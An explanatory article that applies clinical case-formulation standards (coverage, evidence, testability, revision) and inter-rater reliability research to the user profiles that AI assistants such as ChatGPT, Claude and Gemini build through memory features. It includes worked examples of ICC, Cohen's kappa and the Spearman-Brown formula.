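# Judging AI user models by the standards of clinical case formulation

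## What is a case formulation, and what does an AI system's user model contain?

A case formulation is a clinician's written explanation of one person's difficulties. *Psychodynamic case formulations without technical language* (Sørbye, Dahl and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a set of hypotheses about what caused a patient's problems, what triggered them and what maintains them. Psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers write formulations, which some call case conceptualisations. In the United States, a psychiatrist must be able to produce one to pass the board examinations.

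An AI system's user model is comparable to a case formulation. It consists of whatever the system stores or infers about a particular user and uses to shape its responses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now all carry information about a user from one conversation into the next, and some of that information is inferred by the system rather than typed by the user. Clinical researchers have been testing formulations since the 1960s, and their standards suggest asking whether a user model's claims about a person are justified and whether the system revises them when it should.

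### Formulation and diagnosis

A diagnosis assigns a person to a category. Two people with panic disorder share a list of symptoms, but the diagnosis leaves open why each of them panics, why it began when it did and why it hasn't stopped. A formulation tries to answer those questions for one of them. Horowitz, whom Sørbye and colleagues quote, wrote that it fills "a gap that otherwise would exist between diagnosis and treatment": the clinician picks a treatment partly on the strength of the explanation. (Definitions differ on whether the treatment plan belongs inside the formulation or merely follows from it.)

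The explanation also depends on the therapist who writes it. Flinn, Braham and das Nair (2014) point out in *How reliable are case formulations?* that a cognitive therapist will tend to look for patterns of thought and a psychodynamic therapist for unconscious processes. A formulation may cover a single problem or all of the person's problems.

### The four contents, and two kinds of claim

Most models of case formulation include the person's symptoms and problems, the events that precipitated them, earlier events that predisposed the person to them, and a mechanism that explains how these are connected.

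In an invented case, Marta, a 34-year-old accountant, sees a psychologist because she has slept badly for three months and has twice had a panic attack before a client meeting. In the spring her firm promoted her to a job where she presents figures to clients. She remembers her father reading her school mistakes aloud at dinner. The psychologist writes that Marta expects any visible mistake to bring contempt. To avoid mistakes, she rehearses until two in the morning and lets a colleague take the questions, so she arrives exhausted and never finds out what would happen if she made one.

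Some of this is descriptive because it restates what Marta said or did. The rest is inferential because it goes beyond that to a belief, a motive or a cause. All four contents include some of each.

| Content | Descriptive claim | Inferential claim |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | She sleeps badly and has had two panic attacks | The two are parts of one problem |
| Precipitating event | Her firm promoted her in the spring | The promotion set off the panic |
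| Predisposing event | She recalls her father reading her mistakes aloud | Those dinners left her afraid of criticism |
| Explanatory mechanism | She rehearses until two and avoids questions | She does it to escape contempt, and the avoidance keeps the fear going |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong because it combines a fact with a causal claim. The promotion happened, but listing it under "precipitating events" implies that it helped trigger Marta's insomnia, which might have started with a noisy neighbour. Descriptive claims can be false too (she may misremember those dinners), but the two kinds of claim differ in how one checks them. A transcript of the session can settle whether Marta said something, but not whether she fears contempt.

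Real formulations have the same division. Sørbye and colleagues print two accounts of one patient that two clinicians wrote independently after the same assessment. Both record an authoritarian father, long-standing trouble with decisions and a romantic relationship that the patient gave up. One clinician calls the childhood stable and secure, while the other thinks the father's manner affected the whole family. The second clinician also says the patient has an "aggression impairment" and a strong need for proof of being good enough. Neither of these last two claims has a counterpart in the first account. This pattern is common. Flinn and colleagues cite an earlier review of cognitive formulations in which clinicians agreed well on the descriptive parts of a case and less well as the claims became more inferential and theory-driven.

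### A formulation as a revisable hypothesis

The definition uses the word "hypotheses". A hypothesis can turn out false, so whoever writes one ought to know what would count against it. Marta's psychologist could ask her to present without the late rehearsal and to leave one small error uncorrected. Suppose the clients don't mind. If her panic then fades over the next few weeks, the explanation has gained some support. If it continues unchanged, the psychologist should consider other explanations, perhaps her health or something going on at home.

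A formulation that was correct when written can also go out of date. Suppose Marta moves to a job with no client meetings, or her treatment works. A clinician who still relies on the spring formulation in the winter is then using a description that no longer fits her. A formulation may therefore need revising because it was wrong or because the patient or her circumstances have changed, and the two reasons call for different evidence.

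Flinn and colleagues report the clinical psychologist Gillian Butler's view that there is no single correct way to formulate a case, so clinicians with the same information and even the same theory may well produce different accounts. If she is right, we should expect some disagreement, and low agreement is weaker evidence of bad work than it looks. Flinn and colleagues acknowledge the tension but insist that formulations must not be wholly subjective, which seems the better position for anything that guides action. Two good accounts of Marta may differ in emphasis, but if under one she should face the clients and under the other she should avoid them, at least one is likely to harm her.

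### How an AI system comes to have a user model

A language model, the program that generates an assistant's replies, does not by itself retain anything between conversations. It works from its context, the text it receives for the current conversation. To carry information about a user into later conversations, the software around the model has to store that information and add it to their contexts. Developers do this in three main ways, and many products combine them.

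Suppose Marta also uses an assistant to prepare her slides. The system's simplest method of remembering her is to save a note during a chat, such as "presents figures to clients", and keep it in a list. Another method is retrieval, in which the system stores old conversations unchanged. When Marta asks about "the deck from March", it searches them and adds the relevant passage to the context. The third method uses a background process that reads across many conversations and writes a profile, which it rewrites as new material comes in. The profile might contain the sentence "prepares heavily and worries about being judged".

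These methods differ in how much the system infers about the user and when. A note usually stays close to something the user said. Retrieval returns the user's own words, and any interpretation happens when the system replies. A background profile stores interpretations made in advance, so a conclusion can persist after the remarks behind it are no longer available. The profile is the method closest to a clinical formulation, and it most needs to be held to the same standards.

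### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

In about two years, ChatGPT's memory has gone from notes to a profile of the user. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company began testing memory in February 2024 with a small share of users, who could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. A parent who mentioned that their toddler loved jellyfish might later get a birthday card with a jellyfish on it. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of the system, dates the launch of these "saved memories" to April 2024. It acknowledges that ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation, that it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that the memories became outdated.

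In April 2025, ChatGPT also started to draw on all of a user's past conversations. OpenAI now describes this as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that goes through the chat history and curates memories without the user having to ask.

In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison used a prompt that was circulating online to make ChatGPT print its stored text about him. Because the model itself produced the printout, it is good evidence of the profile's contents but perhaps not an exact copy. One entry places him in Half Moon Bay, California, and includes the evidence that he had referred to the town explicitly in chats about restaurants, elections and travel. This is a descriptive claim with its supporting evidence. Another entry, that he "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone", is an inference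 about what he wants, and a sample of chats is limited evidence for "always".

A third entry, based on conversations between June and October 2024, describes him as an avid birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans. Willison agreed that he likes pelicans but protested that he had other interests. The entry was in the present tense, although its latest evidence was about seven months old when he published it. Readers can notice this because the entry includes dates, which a bare note would not. The extracts mostly lack the fourth thing a formulation contains, since they list his interests, habits and skills in great detail but include very little about why he does any of it.

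The profile affected ChatGPT's output. When Willison uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume, the picture included a "Half Moon Bay" sign that he hadn't requested. When he asked about it, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a larger version, Dreaming V3, first to paying users in the United States. Earlier dreaming had supplemented the saved notes, and OpenAI writes that it had never been good enough to stand alone. The new architecture builds on dreaming itself and revises entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and a request for takeaway food then brings up restaurants near home. Clinicians would recognise this kind of revision, although it mostly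 depends on the date and doesn't require anyone to notice that an earlier belief about the user was mistaken.

OpenAI evaluates the system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current. It reports that the system recalls relevant facts better than earlier versions did, and does substantially better on questions whose right answer depends on the passage of time. These three measures are sensible, but a system could do well on all of them while making unsupported inferences about its users, because none of them tests whether an inference was justified. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a sample itinerary for Singapore, ChatGPT describes the user's need for air conditioning as "unusually strict". The reply doesn't show whether the user said so or the system inferred it from a few remarks about hotels.

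Users can view, correct and add to ChatGPT's memory summary page, but the page does not show the whole user model. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it does not display individually. Those sources can include past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail. ChatGPT may also list sources beneath a personalised reply, but that list may be incomplete too. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* warns that a wrong assumption can shape every later answer and is the hardest thing to see, unlike a wrong fact, which a user can spot and delete in seconds.

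Anthropic's Claude has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Its older memory, which some enterprise customers still have, is a summary that the system refreshes every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, searches past conversations on request for paying users, and leaves out sensitive matters such as health and religion unless the user opts in. Google's Gemini remembers details and preferences from past chats by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. It can also draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page where paying US subscribers can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and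 edit*).

### Measuring agreement

To check whether claims about a person are more than a single observer's impression, clinical researchers first have several people judge the same case. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which those people agree. Researchers mostly measure it with two statistics.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical ratings, such as scores for quality on a rating scale. It is the share of all the variation in the scores that comes from real differences between cases:

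ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance between raters + leftover error)

Suppose one rater scores three formulations 1, 3 and 5, and another scores them 2, 4 and 6. They rank the formulations identically, but the second rater always scores one point higher. The variance between formulations is 4, the variance between raters is 0.5 and there is no other variance, so the ICC is 4 ÷ 4.5, or 0.89. If the raters' scores matched, the ICC would be 1. If the scores were unrelated to the formulations, it would be about 0.

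An ICC can describe the reliability of one typical rater or of the average of a whole panel. In a study by Mumma and Smith that Flinn and colleagues summarise, the same data gave ICCs of 0.33 to 0.63 for single ratings and 0.83 to 0.94 for the average of ten raters. The average is more reliable because individual quirks tend to cancel out. If ICC is the single-rater figure, the figure for the average of *k* raters is *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC), which turns 0.33 into 0.83 when *k* is 10. A patient normally has one clinician, so the single-rater figure is usually the one to look for.

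Cohen's kappa is for categories. Imagine that two people read 50 claims from a user profile and label each one descriptive or inferential.

| | Second rater: descriptive | Second rater: inferential |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: descriptive | 30 | 5 |
| First rater: inferential | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 40 of the 50 claims, or 80%, but some of that agreement is luck. Each of them labelled 70% of the claims "descriptive", so two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the claims. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. If both had labelled 90% of the claims "descriptive" and still agreed on 40, the agreement expected by chance would have been 82% and kappa would have been slightly below zero.

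Neither statistic measures whether an account is true. Two clinicians with the same training can make the same mistake about Marta, and two copies of one language model can do so even more easily. Researchers also distinguish inter-rater reliability from test–retest reliability, which is whether an account stays the same over time. High test–retest reliability isn't always desirable in a user model, because the user's circumstances can change. A profile of Marta that reads the same a year after she left the job with the client meetings has perfect test–retest reliability but is wrong about her working life.

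## What makes a case formulation good?

Clinicians have no single agreed standard for a good formulation. Bucci, French and Berry found eight measures of quality that met the criteria of their 2016 review, *Measures Assessing the Quality of Case Conceptualization*, and researchers have published others since. Some of the disagreement is about what belongs in a formulation. *The key components of a clinical psychology formulation* (2024) aimed to settle that with a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements over several rounds to try to reach agreement. The study consulted only clinical psychologists in the UK, and 51% dropped out between rounds, according to an interview with Naomi Thrower in Psychology Tools' *Insights*.

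Still, the existing measures and guidelines overlap a good deal. Most of their criteria fall into seven groups, which are applied here to the psychologist's account of Marta.

| Criterion | What it requires of the account of Marta |
|---|---|
| Coverage | It includes her problems, what set them off, what predisposed her to them and a mechanism |
| Fit with evidence | Each claim rests on something she said or did, or on something the psychologist saw |
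| Coherence | The parts don't contradict each other, and a fear of contempt really would lead to rehearsing until two |
| Economy | It leaves out facts and assumptions that explain nothing |
| Use for planning | The psychologist can tell from it what to work on first |
| Testability | It implies something that could turn out false, such as that her panic will fade if she stops rehearsing late |
| Collaboration | Marta helped to build it and finds that it makes sense of her experience |

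The criteria can conflict. Adding another childhood event makes the account of Marta more complete but less economical, and also less well supported if she barely mentioned the event. What a total score means therefore depends on which criteria the points came from.

### How each instrument produces a score

The simplest instrument is the Case Formulation Content Coding Method, which Eells and colleagues published in 1998. Coders separately mark which of the four contents a written formulation includes, then discuss their disagreements until they settle them. Sørbye and colleagues explain that the number of contents present can measure completeness. Eells and colleagues used the method on 56 formulations that clinicians at an outpatient clinic had written at intake. Of these, 95% contained descriptive information, but fewer than half gave predisposing life events or a psychological mechanism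 to explain the problem.

The Integrated Case Formulation Scale also rates a formulation's contents, but it adds a rating of how well the writer has connected them. Psychiatrists developed it for written summaries of a patient's history. It has 12 content items and 6 integration items. The rater gives each item 2 points for full and clear coverage, 1 for partial or unclear coverage, and 0 if the material is missing, extremely unclear, implausible or irrelevant. The maximum score is 36, including 24 points for content.

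The Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale is used to rate meetings rather than documents. In a team formulation, a psychologist helps the staff who look after a patient reach a shared explanation of that patient's difficulties. *Inter‐rater reliability of the Team Formulation Quality Rating Scale (TFQS)* (Thompson, Haddock and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale's 15 items, which a rater scores from 0 to 2 while listening to a recording. Seven concern the structure of the meeting, such as its opening, pacing and summaries. The other eight concern content: a description of the patient, problems, strengths, goals and values, life events, how the team is coping, social and cultural factors, and support plans.

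Raters using Fothergill and Kuyken's Quality of Cognitive Case Formulation Rating Scale give an overall verdict instead of counting parts. In an experiment by Kuyken and colleagues, raters compared clinicians' formulations with a benchmark formulation of the same case and judged 44% to be at least "good enough". Comparison with a benchmark is a better way to judge relevance than counting parts, because the expert who wrote the benchmark also had to decide what to leave out. But someone has to write a benchmark for every case, and a rater may mark down a formulation that is correct but unusual.

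The Case Formulation Quality Checklist has the widest range of criteria. McMurran and colleagues designed it for work with offenders. Brown, Beeley and colleagues (2016), in *Training Probation Officers in Case Formulation for Personality Disordered Offenders*, list its ten items, each of which a rater scores from 1 ("does not meet this criterion") to 4 ("meets this criterion exceptionally well"):

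- narrative, meaning that the account reads as a connected story
- external coherence, or consistency with a psychosocial theory of criminal behaviour
- factual foundation
- internal coherence
- explanatory breadth
- diachronicity, meaning that the account connects the person's past, present and likely future
- simplicity, or freedom from unnecessary details and assumptions
- generativity, meaning that the account produces new hypotheses
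- action orientation, which covers choosing and prioritising treatments
- overall quality

Only one of these, factual foundation, is directly about evidence. The similarly named *Individual case formulation rating scale* (2022), which scores clinicians' formulation diagrams out of 18, puts more emphasis on evidence. A diagram gets no point for its observations if they are "mainly based on supposition or speculation" or if their sources are unclear. Beliefs and moods that connect one event to another must come from the client's own report or from an inference that the evidence clearly justifies. Raters also take off points if the diagram confuses observations with explanations.

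### Which criteria remain advice

The British Psychological Society's *Good Practice Guidelines on the use of psychological formulation* (2011) are recommendations for clinical psychologists and their training courses, although they include a checklist that others have used for audits. The Society's newer guidance is *Assessment, formulation, and diagnosis guidelines (adults)* (Richards, Bunn and colleagues, 2025). Comparing these guidelines with the scales shows which criteria raters score and which the guidelines only recommend.

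| Criterion | Instruments that score it | What remains a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All of them, in some form | Considering whether services have made the problems worse |
| Fit with evidence | McMurran's checklist, the individual scale | Checking a disputed conclusion against other sources |
| Coherence | McMurran's checklist, the integrated and individual scales | Little |
| Economy | McMurran's checklist | Concentrating on what maintains the problem |
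| Use for planning | McMurran's checklist, the team and individual scales | Anticipating setbacks in treatment |
| Testability | McMurran's checklist, in part | Making predictions, testing them and revising the account |
| Collaboration | The team scale, for meetings of staff | Building the formulation with the person |

Only one item is devoted to economy, and that item may not work. Brown and colleagues gave 20 probation officers a five-day course in formulation, which 18 completed. Before and after the course, each officer formulated a fictitious case from a description of about 1,000 words. The average total rose from 24.8 to 29.2 out of 40, but the average for simplicity went from 3.94 to 3.92, almost perfect both times. When the rater compared the officers' work with an expert's formulation of the same cases, the officers had tended to compile long lists of problem behaviours, whereas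 the expert had picked out the important ones. An officer could therefore get nearly full marks for simplicity without deciding what mattered, perhaps because the rater treated a plain list as simple when it contained few assumptions.

*Case Formulation in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Psychosis* (Spencer, 2024) reports a Delphi study on hearing voices and persecutory delusions. The international panel concluded that formulations should be parsimonious and focus on whatever keeps the problem going. By that standard, including a full childhood history could make a formulation worse.

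A formulation is supposed to be testable, but written formulations can score poorly on this. Butler's definition of a formulation as "a hypothesis to be tested" appears in teaching material such as Bild's *An introduction to psychological formulation* (2020), and the 2011 checklist includes an item on whether a formulation can be used to make and test predictions. Matrunola, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of team formulation practice in an Early Intervention Service*, applied that checklist to 16 written team formulations from a psychosis service in Glasgow. Three of the 16 met the item on predictions, one could be used to anticipate how the patient would respond to treatment, and four suggested which interventions to put first. Between 88% and 100% met each item on theory and assessment. Matrunola and colleagues acknowledge that the team may have discussed predictions without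 writing them down, though unrecorded predictions are hard to check later.

None of the instruments includes a check on whether a prediction came true. They can't measure revision either, because a rater sees one document, diagram or meeting from one point in time. Richards and colleagues write that a formulation is "always open to revision as new information comes to light", but a clinician who never revised one would not lose points for it on any of these scales. To score revision, a rater would need at least two versions of the formulation and a record of what happened in between.

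Formulations can score high on collaboration even when the patient did not help construct them. In Glasgow, 94% to 100% of the formulations met each of the three collaboration items, although patients had not taken part in the meetings and staff brought them into the discussion only afterwards. The relevant item refers to constructing the formulation with the "service user / team", so working with colleagues was enough. Thompson and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of staff meetings on acute psychiatric wards. Collaboration scored highest of the 15 items, with an average of 1.84 out of 2. Goals and values, the item closest to what the patient wanted, scored lowest, with an average of 0.64.

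Richards and colleagues are more specific about involving the person. They describe formulation as shared sense-making that starts from the client's account, in language the client finds meaningful. If the two disagree about an assessment, the psychologist should try to understand the client's position and may look for further evidence, but need not change the conclusion. The psychologist must then document the discussion openly, and the client may seek another opinion. This rule seems reasonable for inferential claims, since Marta could be wrong about why she panics, but it would be odd to apply it to a claim about what job she has.

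### How reliably people can score a formulation

A quality score is useful only if another rater would give a similar one. When its developers first tested the team scale, two researchers rated eight meetings. The ICC for the total score was .585, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) ran from −1.675 to .920, which is so wide that the scale's reliability remained almost unknown.

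Thompson and colleagues had two raters score 19 meetings and found much better agreement. The ICC was .926 for the total (interval .820 to .971), .660 for the structure items and .733 for the content items. A total is usually more reliable than its parts, but this gap is surprisingly large. If the raters' errors in one section had been unrelated to their errors in the other, sections with these reliabilities could have produced a total of at most about .82. To reach .926, disagreements in one section must have tended to offset disagreements in the other, which could easily happen by chance with 19 meetings. The bottom of the interval is probably a safer figure to expect elsewhere. Both raters had also trained with one of the scale's developers and continued to meet her for supervision while they worked, which most users of the scale will not do.

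Agreement on single items varied far more. Cohen's kappa was .838 for support plans, .673 for life events, .378 for goals and values, and .212 for how the team was coping. Agreement on the last two was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Some items also hardly distinguished one meeting from another. For example, the main rater gave 40 of 46 meetings a 1 for identifying problems. So the total score is good enough to compare groups of meetings, but a psychologist who wants to know what to improve would be relying on item scores that another rater might not have given.

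The people who lead the meetings are not a good substitute for independent raters. Ward psychologists scored their own meetings on an adapted version of the scale, also out of 30, and gave an average of 22.8, while the independent rater's average was 17.5. The two averages come from partly different sets of meetings, so the five-point gap is approximate. Across the 39 meetings that had both ratings, the correlation between the scores was only .333.

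Evidence for the other instruments is thinner:

- McMurran and Bruford, in *Case formulation quality checklist*, report that the checklist showed good reliability and internal consistency, although they went on to interview ten professionals who had used it because users thought it could be improved.
- For the individual scale, Hallam, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a training programme in individual case formulation skills*, cite earlier work with an inter-rater reliability of .57.
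- Matrunola and colleagues obtained a kappa of .67 for the 2011 checklist, but from only three formulations.

The earlier work on the individual scale also reported an internal consistency of .91, which means that diagrams with a high score on one item tended to score high on the others. This differs from agreement between raters, because a single rater who likes neat diagrams could produce high internal consistency.

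In their own study, Hallam and colleagues report that two raters' totals were within 4 points of each other for 72.7% of diagrams. This is weak evidence that the raters agreed, because the standard deviation of the final scores was 1.87. A margin of 4 points covers most of the differences between diagrams, so two raters could often come that close without judging the diagrams in the same way.

A rater can also respond to vocabulary. In Brown and colleagues' study, the study's lead alone marked all the probation officers' formulations, without knowing which came from before the course. She still guessed correctly for 81% of them, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that terms taught on the course may have given the later ones away. Some of the improvement could therefore come from officers sounding more like psychologists. An earlier evaluation by Minoudis and colleagues, *An evaluation of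 case formulation training and consultation with probation officers*, used the same checklist and the same two cases with an independent rater and found no significant improvement. However, its training was much shorter, at four two-hour sessions plus monthly case discussions, which could also explain the difference.

### Why a fuller formulation can score too well

Suppose Marta describes the insomnia, the panic attacks and the promotion at her first appointment, but doesn't mention her childhood. One psychologist writes that the promotion seems to have set off the panic and that the reason is still unclear. A colleague working from the same notes adds a critical parent and a fear of contempt. Under the Content Coding Method, the cautious formulation contains two of the four contents and the speculative one contains all four. The colleague may turn out to be right, but she had no grounds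 for the claims that raised her score, and the coders can't tell because they read the formulation and not the interview.

Something like this could affect published figures for completeness. In the 425 psychodynamic formulations that Sørbye and colleagues coded, 99% included predisposing events and 98% included a mechanism, compared with fewer than half in the clinic that Eells and colleagues studied. The seven clinicians had 10 to 25 years' experience, and they had a two-hour interview and the patient's history to work from, which must account for some of the difference. But their instructions also required each formulation to include a "core neurotic conflict" and the stressors to which the patient was assumed to be vulnerable. A clinician who followed the instructions would supply a mechanism whether or not the interview had revealed one. (One of the seven still left out precipitating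 stressors half the time.)

The coding was also generous, so a formulation could get credit for a mechanism while explaining rather little. Sørbye and colleagues print one passage about the indecisive patient with the authoritarian father as an example of an inferred mechanism, but nearly all of it is history, including a frightening eye haemorrhage. The closest thing to an explanation is that the patient was reluctant to marry "for fear of being limited by all the responsibilities".

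The Integrated Case Formulation Scale offers some protection because a rater can give 0 to an implausible claim, but plausibility is an easy standard to meet. For example, nearly anyone who panics before presentations could plausibly have had a critical father, so a rater who couldn't check that claim against the case history would accept it.

Even the scales with items on evidence give those items little weight, and because item scores are added together, good coverage can make up for bad evidence. On the individual scale, a formulation directly loses 1 point out of 18 if most of its observations are based on speculation. On McMurran's checklist, the worst score for factual foundation takes off 3 points, so a formulation with no factual basis could in principle still score 37 out of 40, though a sensible rater would presumably take points off for other items too.

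Hallam and colleagues avoided some of this by requiring basic accuracy before a diagram could be scored. They treated a diagram as unrateable if it scored zero on two of the first three dimensions, which concern whether the information is complete, relevant and accurately sourced. This removed 17 of the 39 final diagrams, most of them presumably by beginners, since over half of the participants were starting their training as clinical psychologists. Many could not describe a client's problems without adding interpretation, even though they were working from a plain written summary. Raters using the individual scale can also mark two of its items "not applicable", so a diagram isn't marked down on those items for omitting material the case doesn't call for.

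Coverage scores are still useful because they catch a common failure, leaving out the mechanism, which the 56 intake formulations show. A clinician who has interviewed someone for two hours and has no idea why they are ill probably hasn't thought hard enough. Too much caution can also do harm. The probation officers in the study by Brown and colleagues said they listed every problem behaviour and avoided hypotheses because they feared a legal challenge to anything they couldn't clearly support with evidence. This made their formulations easier to defend in court but less useful for deciding what to do.

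A formulation should be judged in light of how much information the writer had. Richards and colleagues state that a psychologist should not make a diagnosis "if insufficient information is available". They give no equally direct rule for formulation, though they note that many of their principles apply to both. The 2011 guidelines come closer. They acknowledge that not every standard will be possible or appropriate in every formulation, which is a reason not to treat the number of standards met as a grade. This applies even more to a user model, because an assistant that has only helped Marta with her slides knows far less about her than her psychologist does. In most such cases, the assistant should leave the mechanism blank.

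## How far do clinicians agree when they formulate the same case?

In 1966 Philip Seitz reported on a group of six psychoanalysts who had spent three years trying to agree on formulations. They agreed in very few cases. Seitz thought they had made complicated inferences at too deep a level and trusted their intuitions without checking them against the case material. They had also concentrated on different parts of each case. In a passage that Spencer quotes, he wrote that "each of us tends to be only partly right".

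Other researchers responded by making the task narrower. Lester Luborsky, whom Flinn and colleagues credit with the first reliable method, had judges read a patient's stories about dealings with other people and pick out what the patient wishes for, how others respond and how the patient then reacts. Later versions add standard lists of answers. In a 1988 study of 35 patients, two clinicians first described these patterns in their own words, and research assistants then translated each description into the standard categories. The translated descriptions agreed with weighted kappas of .61 to .70, which give partial credit for near misses. But the translation loses anything about the patient that isn't on the list.

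By 2014 Flinn and colleagues had found 18 studies of agreement, covering 152 patients and about 550 clinicians and raters. Reliability ranged from virtually none (an ICC below .1) to substantial (above .8). Averaging these results would mean little, because the researchers gave clinicians very different tasks and did not always measure agreement between the people who wrote the formulations.

### Agreement falls as claims become more inferential

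Persons, Mooney and Padesky (1995) gave 46 clinicians half a day's training and played them recordings of first interviews with two anxious, depressed patients, 12 minutes of one interview and all of the other. The clinicians listed each patient's overt problems, then used a list supplied by the researchers to rate how strongly various beliefs applied to the patient.

Spencer, whose tables are the source of the figures here, reports that the researchers compared the clinicians' problem lists with their own. For the patient whose whole session they had heard, between 67% and 100% of the clinicians identified each problem. For the other patient the range was 13% to 98%, so almost everyone missed at least one problem, perhaps because 12 minutes was too short. Agreement about beliefs was worse, even though the clinicians were given a list and didn't have to think of the beliefs themselves. The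 ICC for a single clinician ranged from .07 to .70, and was lowest for one patient's "if … then" rules, such as "if I make a mistake, people will despise me".

Persons and Bertagnolli (1999), in *Inter-rater reliability of cognitive-behavioral case formulations of depression*, repeated the experiment with 47 clinicians and three depressed women. The clinicians identified 67% of the overt problems, and their ratings of underlying beliefs had an average single-clinician reliability of .37. Clinicians who rate a belief "in general" could have different situations in mind, since someone may feel inadequate when speaking in public but not at home. Persons and Bertagnolli therefore named a specific situation for some of the ratings, but agreement did not improve. This suggests that the clinicians actually disagreed about what the women believed.

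Kuyken and colleagues (2005) ran the largest of the cognitive experiments, reported in *The reliability and quality of cognitive case formulation*. At training workshops, 115 practitioners received background information about a depressed woman, "Anna", and watched a five-minute video of an actor playing her. Each then filled in a diagram designed by the cognitive therapist Judith Beck, who supplied a benchmark formulation. The practitioners agreed with one another and with Beck on most descriptive parts of the case, but agreed less on the parts that needed more theory-driven inference. Spencer reports that between 7% and 73% of practitioners matched Beck, depending on the component. Only 44% of the formulations were at least "good enough".

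Dudley, Park, James and Dodgson (2010) found much the same for psychosis. In their study, 82 mental health staff watched a 30-minute role-played assessment and read a timeline of the patient's history. Agreement with an expert benchmark ranged from 32% to 92%. It was highest for overt behaviour and lower for core beliefs and the assumptions that follow from them. Three experts had each formulated the case, and the benchmark kept only the items on which all three agreed. The 32% looks worse given that the benchmark left out the points on which the experts disagreed.

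Both these studies used percentage agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Even so, Flinn and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the items reached 70%, a common threshold for good reliability. The result was the same when they looked only at accredited clinicians.

Clinicians disagree about more than theory. In 1983, Wilson and Evans gave 118 clinicians written descriptions of three fictional children and asked them to select the behaviours to treat. Agreement was between 30% and 43%, although everyone had the same facts and nobody had to infer a hidden belief. Deciding which of a child's problems matters most requires judgement, and a list of purely descriptive claims can hide a good deal of disagreement about it.

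### What pooling does to a reliability figure

The 1995 experiment also yielded a far more flattering set of numbers. For the average of five clinicians, the reliability of the belief ratings ranged from .27 to .92. The ratings were the same ones that gave .07 to .70 for a single clinician, and the whole improvement comes from the Spearman-Brown formula, the rule for averaging *k* raters given earlier:

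- 5 × .07 ÷ (1 + 4 × .07) = .35 ÷ 1.28 = .27
- 5 × .70 ÷ (1 + 4 × .70) = 3.5 ÷ 3.8 = .92

The formula works because averaging reduces error without changing the real differences between the beliefs. At a reliability of .07, real differences make up 7% of the variance and error 93%. If five clinicians' errors are unrelated, averaging cuts the error variance to a fifth, or 18.6% of the original variance. The reliability of the average is then .07 ÷ (.07 + .186), which is again .27.

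Several other researchers reported both kinds of figure. Rosenberg and colleagues (1986) had clinicians rate how relevant various statements were to each of five patients. Mumma and Smith (2001), cited earlier, had ten psychologists rate short scenarios about four women.

| Study | One rater | Average of several | Raters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg and colleagues | .14 to .88 | .39 to .97 | 4 or 5 |
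| Persons, Mooney and Padesky | .07 to .70 | .27 to .92 | 5 |
| Persons and Bertagnolli | .13 to .66 | .44 to .91 | 5 |
| Mumma and Smith | .33 to .63 | .83 to .94 | 10 |

A pooled figure predicts how well the average opinion of five clinicians would match the average opinion of another five. This is useful to a researcher who intends to use panels, but of little use for judging the reliability of Marta's psychologist, who works alone. Adding judges can also raise the figure to almost any level. If a single clinician's reliability were .07, a panel of 54 would have a reliability of .80, though each member would be as unreliable as before. Averaging also would not remove a mistake that all 54 shared.

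The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single judge when a paper gives only the pooled figure. Collins and Messer (1991) reported ICCs of .81 to .95 for panels of five, which correspond to about .46 to .79 for one judge. The difference matters when comparing schools of therapy. Flinn and colleagues found that psychodynamic formulations seemed somewhat more reliable than cognitive ones, but they warned that the psychodynamic researchers had more often pooled their judges or supplied standard categories.

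### Whose agreement the figure describes

In many of these experiments, clinicians write formulations and raters read them. A high ICC among the raters is easy to mistake for agreement among the clinicians.

In Mumma and Smith's study, for example, one clinical psychologist and three trainees watched videotaped interviews and, working independently in pairs, wrote scenarios describing how each woman typically thought, felt and behaved in a distressing situation. The ICCs in the table concern the ten psychologists who read the finished scenarios. Separate evidence about the writers is fairly encouraging. When two of them had described similar situations for a patient, their scenarios tended to contain similar thoughts, feelings and dealings with other people. But there were only four writers, and a scenario covers much less than a whole formulation.

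In a 1983 study by DeWitt and colleagues, two teams of clinicians formulated the cases of 18 patients with pathological grief, and raters scored the similarity of the two teams' formulations from 1 to 7. Spencer reports a mean of 3.6 and calls the agreement poor, and Sørbye and colleagues cite a lower figure, 2.9. Flinn and colleagues class the study as showing moderate reliability, apparently because the ICCs they extracted measure agreement between the raters rather than between the teams. These ICCs can be high even when the teams' formulations have little in common, as long as the raters agree on how similar they are.

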